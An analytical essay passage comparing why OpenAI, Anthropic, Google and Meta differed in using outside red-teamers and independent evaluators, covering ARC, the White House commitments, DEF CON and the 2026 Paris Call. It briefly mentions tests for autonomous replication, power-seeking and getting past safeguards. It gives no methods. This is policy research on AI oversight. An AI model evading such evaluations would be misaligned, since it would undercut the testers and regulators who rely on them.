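Most of the 100 questions are not about outside testing, so a lower score is not evidence that a company's outside testing became weaker. A company can improve that testing considerably and still fall in the ranking because it has become more secretive about its data. Google lost six points between the 2024 and 2025 editions, but in that time it also began publishing summaries of what independent groups had found in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

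## Why the developers' practices differed

OpenAI published the fullest explanation for using outside testers, but not until November 2024, long after most of the releases compared here. Ahmad and colleagues write that outsiders can discover new risks, find ways past safeguards, supply expertise, and give an assessment that people will trust more because the testers have less of a conflict of interest. They add that a company's own staff may be better suited to some work, such as early testing that shows where outsiders should look, or testing when legal problems or the need to protect intellectual property make it impractical to invite anyone else.

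Google said in 2023 that it wanted outside partners to find blind spots in its tests of Gemini. There is no comparable public account of why Google launched Bard, or Meta launched Llama 2, without naming an independent evaluator, so any explanation of those decisions is largely inference.

The sample is also very small, with about a dozen relevant models from four companies. Google and Meta shared several traits, such as their size and their dependence on advertising, any one of which could explain the same pattern. The most informative cases are those in which a company changed its practice or did something that a proposed explanation would not predict.

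### Large in-house staffs

A company with enough employees may not need outsiders to test its models. At the end of 2022, Alphabet had about 190,000 employees and Meta about 86,000, while OpenAI had a few hundred and Anthropic fewer. If size were decisive, Google and Meta would have tested mainly with their own employees, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have recruited outside testers. Three of the four companies roughly fit this pattern. The 80,000 employees who tried Bard were about two-fifths of Alphabet's workforce. Google also had its own ethics researchers and promised in May 2021 to double their number, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Fox Business. OpenAI was much less likely to have a nuclear specialist or a chemist on staff.

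Llama 2 is harder to explain this way. Meta was more than a hundred times the size of OpenAI, yet it hired contract workers and vendors to attack the model. Google had also paid a vendor's crowdworkers to label LaMDA's answers. Both companies evidently used outside workers even though they had large staffs.

Google's size may explain why it needed few hired testers for Bard. But employees and vendors can't provide the independent judgement of a group such as ARC, so size doesn't explain why neither Google nor Meta invited one to test its models.

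The number of employees also does not explain why Google's practice changed during 2023. The company was about as large in December as it had been in March, but by December it was giving Gemini to independent groups for testing.

### Keeping models unreleased

Google kept LaMDA and PaLM from the general public, and it had refused to let outside researchers try LaMDA's predecessor, Meena. It opened Bard to the public after six weeks with 10,000 trusted testers and no documented independent evaluation. Google may have seen no need for outside evaluation of models that few people could use, but that would not explain why it apparently released Bard without any.

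Google's earlier caution could still have mattered indirectly, because outside testing takes preparation. OpenAI had already arranged outside testing for DALL-E 2 when it began recruiting experts for GPT-4. Google had kept its language models internal during those years, so it may have had no such arrangements ready in February 2023, and six weeks was little time to make them. This explanation is plausible but has no direct evidence behind it, and Google did manage to organise 10,000 trusted testers in the same period.

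OpenAI and Anthropic both let outsiders attack unreleased models, either long before a launch or when no launch was planned.

### Reputation, secrecy and search revenue

Google had more to lose from an embarrassing chatbot than OpenAI did. Alphabet's revenue in 2022 was nearly $283 billion, most of it from search advertising. Insiders told the Journal that executives feared a public demonstration could damage that business and Google's reputation. Some employees were thinking of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users had goaded into supporting Adolf Hitler in 2016. Google said it had to be more thoughtful than smaller start-ups about releasing AI.

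Unlike most of the other explanations, this one is supported by testimony from insiders. But they were talking about public demonstrations, and a test under a confidentiality agreement carries a much smaller risk and may even prevent public embarrassment. Bard's costly mistake about a telescope showed that a company worried mainly about its reputation had good reason to pay a few outsiders to find such mistakes first.

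Fear for its reputation better explains how little Google disclosed. A cautious company would be reluctant to name its testers, let them publish, or release its failure rates. Google behaved this way with both Bard and Gemini, and still did in 2025. *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, records that the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not mention external testing at first. Twelve days later, Google added a reference to outside testers without identifying them.

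Secrecy about the technology is a weaker reason to exclude outside testers. OpenAI kept much about GPT-4's training secret and still let outside experts test the model. Testers who type prompts and read answers don't need to know how the company built the model.

Meta also complicates this explanation. Like Google, it depended on advertising, and its Galactica model had already embarrassed it. Yet eight months later it published the weights of Llama 2 and described its red teaming much more fully than Google did for Bard.

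### The harms each company feared most

A company that worries mainly about offensive or biased answers can test for them with employees, crowdworkers or software, but testing for weapons risks requires experts, whom the company may not employ.

Google and Meta tested their early models mainly for offensive, biased or false answers. OpenAI and Anthropic were also concerned about models that could help make weapons or act on their own, and they brought in ARC and biosecurity experts.

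Comparisons within one company are better evidence, because its size, finances and managers stay roughly the same. Anthropic used crowdworkers for harms that ordinary people can recognise, and specialists for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also chose testers to suit the harm. Ahmad and colleagues write that for GPT-4 the company prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and "autonomous capabilities and power-seeking behavior". For DALL-E 3, experience with misleading images and bias in how images represent people was more relevant.

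The systems OpenAI invited outsiders to test included DALL-E 2, which was known to produce sexual images and stereotypes. Google relied mostly on employees and crowdworkers to test LaMDA for similar harms. Meta tested whether Llama 2 would help with weapons but named no outside experts. The harm a company feared seems to have strongly influenced which skills it looked for in testers, and to have had less influence on whether it looked for independent people.

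External testers may also have influenced which risks the developers worried about. A company that invites biosecurity researchers will hear a lot about biosecurity and may worry about it more as a result.

### ARC's links to OpenAI and Anthropic

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC in 2021, had previously run a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models (getting them to do what people intend). Anthropic's founders had also worked at OpenAI. In 2017 Christiano and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with four others. It was an influential paper on the method that developers later used to train chat models.

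A company takes a risk when it gives outsiders access to an unreleased model, and that risk is easier to take with former colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic had the closest ties to ARC and were the only two companies known to have let it test their models. The ties very likely made a difference, but neither company has said so publicly.

Google DeepMind also had some ties to ARC. Three of Christiano's co-authors on the 2017 paper worked at DeepMind, and he co-wrote the paper on extreme risks with Shevlane and colleagues. But there is no public sign that ARC tested a Google model in these years. DeepMind was a separate laboratory from the Google teams that launched Bard, so its researchers' contacts may have been of little use to those teams. ARC's ties at OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to the people who decided on releases.

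The companies also had few alternatives. In 2023 a developer that wanted an outside test of autonomous replication may have had nobody else to ask. More testers are available now. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, lists testers including SecureBio for biology, Pattern Labs for cyberattacks, Apollo Research for deception, and government bodies in the United States and Britain.

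Personal ties to ARC explain at most the tests that ARC itself ran. They have little to do with why OpenAI also recruited more than 50 experts or why Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers.

### Meta's commitment to open release

Meta argues that outsiders make open models safer by studying them, and its researchers expected this help with OPT and BlenderBot 3. A company that expects such help after a release may see less need for independent testers before it.

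But Meta's commitment to publishing model weights could also have led it to do more testing, because it can't recall them once they are published. Its decision to delay one size of Llama 2 for more red teaming suggests that someone at the company reasoned this way. Because the commitment could have either increased or reduced outside testing, it doesn't explain much without further evidence about which effect was stronger.

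Meta's 2026 models provide a little evidence that developers are less likely to use outside testers when they release a model's weights. Meta named an outside tester, Apollo, for Muse Spark, which it kept closed, but named none for the two open-weight models that followed. Three models are a small sample, though, and Meta may have thought that Apollo's work on Muse Spark covered much of what it needed to know about the later two. Open weights also don't rule out independent review, since METR reviewed OpenAI's method of testing gpt-oss-120b. Google did not publish the weights of LaMDA, PaLM or the model behind Bard, so it must have had other reasons for its practices.

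### Competition after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's success made Google hurry. The company announced Bard the day before Microsoft presented its new Bing chatbot. According to Fox Business, Google said that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products, and that because there was so much excitement it wanted to give Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect. Google was speaking only of a release to testers, but this is close to an admission that competition had affected its standards. It is also consistent with what employees later told reporters about the launch. Sundar Pichai was calmer in an email to staff that February, writing that some of Google's most successful products had not been first to market.

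Independent evaluation is particularly difficult when a developer is in a rush, because agreeing terms with an outside group takes time, and so does the group's work. Competition therefore probably made an outside evaluation of Bard less likely.

Competition after ChatGPT's release cannot explain why Google had not invited independent groups to test LaMDA or PaLM before then, when it had much more time. Competition also did not affect every developer in the same way. OpenAI faced it too and spent about six months on GPT-4's safety, although a company in the lead can more easily take its time.

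By the end of 2023, Google was still trying to catch up with OpenAI, but it compromised between speed and testing. It launched Gemini Pro immediately and held back the more powerful Ultra while it finished its checks, much as Meta had delayed one size of Llama 2.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by AI companies. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists seven: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, most of them already did some internal red teaming, but they had never before all promised to let outside experts test their systems before release.

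In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to red team their major new models internally and externally, with help from independent experts, and to report the results publicly. They also promised to offer rewards or contests for finding faults after a release. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press story, pointed out that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

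Meta released Llama 2 three days before it signed the commitments, so they can't explain how it tested the model. GPT-4, Bard, PaLM 2 and Claude 2 were already public too. Meta may have felt some earlier pressure from the White House's announcement in May of a public test of AI models and from the senators' letter in June. But the work on Llama 2 was well advanced by then, so this pressure more likely influenced its last stages than its basic design.

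The commitments would probably not have covered Llama 2 even if Meta had released it in August. They applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, and Llama 2 was well behind GPT-4.

Gemini is the case in which the commitments probably mattered. Google's first report on the model cites them when it describes the issues that outside partners were testing. The areas that Google later listed for its independent groups also match the White House's list closely:

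| Risks on the White House's list | Areas covered by Gemini Ultra's independent groups |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
| Cyber capabilities | Cybersecurity |
| Models making copies of themselves | Autonomous replication |
| Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | Societal risks, such as unfair treatment of groups |
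| Tool use and control of physical systems | Not listed as a separate area |

The scope of the commitments could also explain why Google described independent testing of Ultra but not of Pro. The commitments arguably covered Ultra, because Google reported better results for Ultra than for GPT-4 on most of the benchmarks it used. They did not cover Pro, which was roughly as capable as GPT-3.5.

Google might have had independent groups test its models even without the White House commitments. Some Google DeepMind researchers had recommended outside evaluation in May, and the commitments may mainly have given more influence to people in the company who already wanted it.

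OpenAI may also have had an indirect influence. When ARC examined GPT-4, few people were testing whether a language model could copy itself. But four months after OpenAI described ARC's work, the White House's list included self-replication. If the list drew on ARC's test, the government helped spread a practice from OpenAI and Anthropic to Google.

### The public test at DEF CON

Three weeks after the White House announcement, all four companies let the public attack their models at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. By the organisers' count, 2,244 people took part. They held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models, one each from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Each participant had 50 minutes and could choose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or make an arithmetic mistake. The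 organisers did not tell participants which company's model they were attacking.

Fifty minutes is far too short for a test like ARC's, and the event came too late to affect the release of GPT-4, Bard or Llama 2. But Google and Meta did let outsiders attack their models when their competitors were doing the same, the government supported the event and participants couldn't tell whose model had failed. This suggests that neither company objected to outside testers on principle. The anonymity also fits the view that they were worried about their reputations, although OpenAI and Anthropic took part on the same terms.

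### Whether the differences lasted

Google and Meta have both used independent testers since then, and Google has become somewhat more open about it. It usually doesn't name the testers, but in December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as partners in testing its models, including Gemini 3. Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on independent external testing for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and weapons.

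Assessors still distinguish between the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises OpenAI for strong external testing and Anthropic for its commitments to third-party audits. The previous winter's edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), found that Meta's safety framework had limited independent oversight, but also judged outside reviews across the industry to be "far from independent".

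### What the Paris Call signatures show

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Google and Meta did not, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. This split could be read as a new form of the 2023 division.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer could probably keep this promise without changing anything it does. The declaration is firmer elsewhere. It commits its signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation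 and under those authorities' oversight. Google or Meta may have objected to that commitment, or to something else in the text, rather than to outside testing.

The list of signatories has also been changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies and says the statement is still open to new endorsements. The Dutch version, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

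A better reason for doubt is that six weeks earlier, on 29 September, Google and Meta had joined OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia in signing a different pledge on outside evaluation, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's safety controls are working. This is outside scrutiny, though not the same as testing a model for dangerous abilities, and the accord does not qualify it with the words "where appropriate".

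*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg drafted the accord himself and that Microsoft did not sign it, but Microsoft signed the Paris Call within six weeks. Its view of outside evaluation probably did not change in that time. Signatures are probably an unreliable guide to such views because companies also weigh who else is signing, which government is asking and what else the document contains.

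Neither document has much force. The accord has no penalties or timetable, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding".

Meta's interest in open weights does not obviously explain its absence from Paris either. The declaration asks developers to acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, but it also defends the benefits of open weights. Its signatories include Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which have both published model weights. Google has since joined another voluntary agreement, the Dumfries House Principles, which a British-American foundation drafted. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft among the signatories.

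The companies' testing practices are therefore better evidence than their signatures. Google has published summaries of independent groups' findings on Gemini 2.5 Pro without signing the Paris Call, and OpenAI and Anthropic were using outside testers years before the Call existed.

### Ranking the explanations

Each case probably had more than one of these causes. Google's failure to arrange an independent evaluation of Bard makes most sense as the result of two. Google had little experience of such evaluations because it had kept its chatbots unreleased for years, and it was in a hurry to release one after ChatGPT came out. Either cause alone is less convincing, since Google had plenty of time before ChatGPT, and OpenAI tested GPT-4 thoroughly under the same competitive pressure.

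The factors below are ranked by how strong the evidence is that each one affected testing at all. A factor can rank high even if it explains testing at only one company or of only one model.

1. **The harms each company feared.** OpenAI has described choosing its testers by the risks of each system, and Anthropic's choices show the same pattern. This explains the testers' skills better than their independence.
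2. **The White House commitments.** Google cited them in its own report, and the dates and the list of risks both match. They can explain only Gemini.
3. **Competition after ChatGPT.** Google's own statement and its employees' accounts both support this for Bard, but they are evidence about the pace of the launch, not about a decision to exclude independent groups.
4. **Fear for reputation and revenue.** Insiders confirmed the fear, but they connected it with public demonstrations. Its effect on confidential testing is a guess.
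5. **Personal links with ARC.** ARC tested models for exactly the two companies with the closest ties to it. With only two companies and one tester, that could be a coincidence, or a sign of how few evaluators there were.
6. **Meta's commitment to open release.** Meta's researchers did expect outsiders to study its models after release, but the same commitment also gave the company a reason to test more beforehand.
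7. **Large in-house staffs.** Google and Meta clearly made use of their employees. But Meta hired vendors anyway, and Google turned to independent groups without becoming any smaller.
8. **Keeping models unreleased.** This is a reasonable account of LaMDA and PaLM, but nobody at Google is on record as giving it as the reason, and on its own it would have led one to expect an independent evaluation of Bard.
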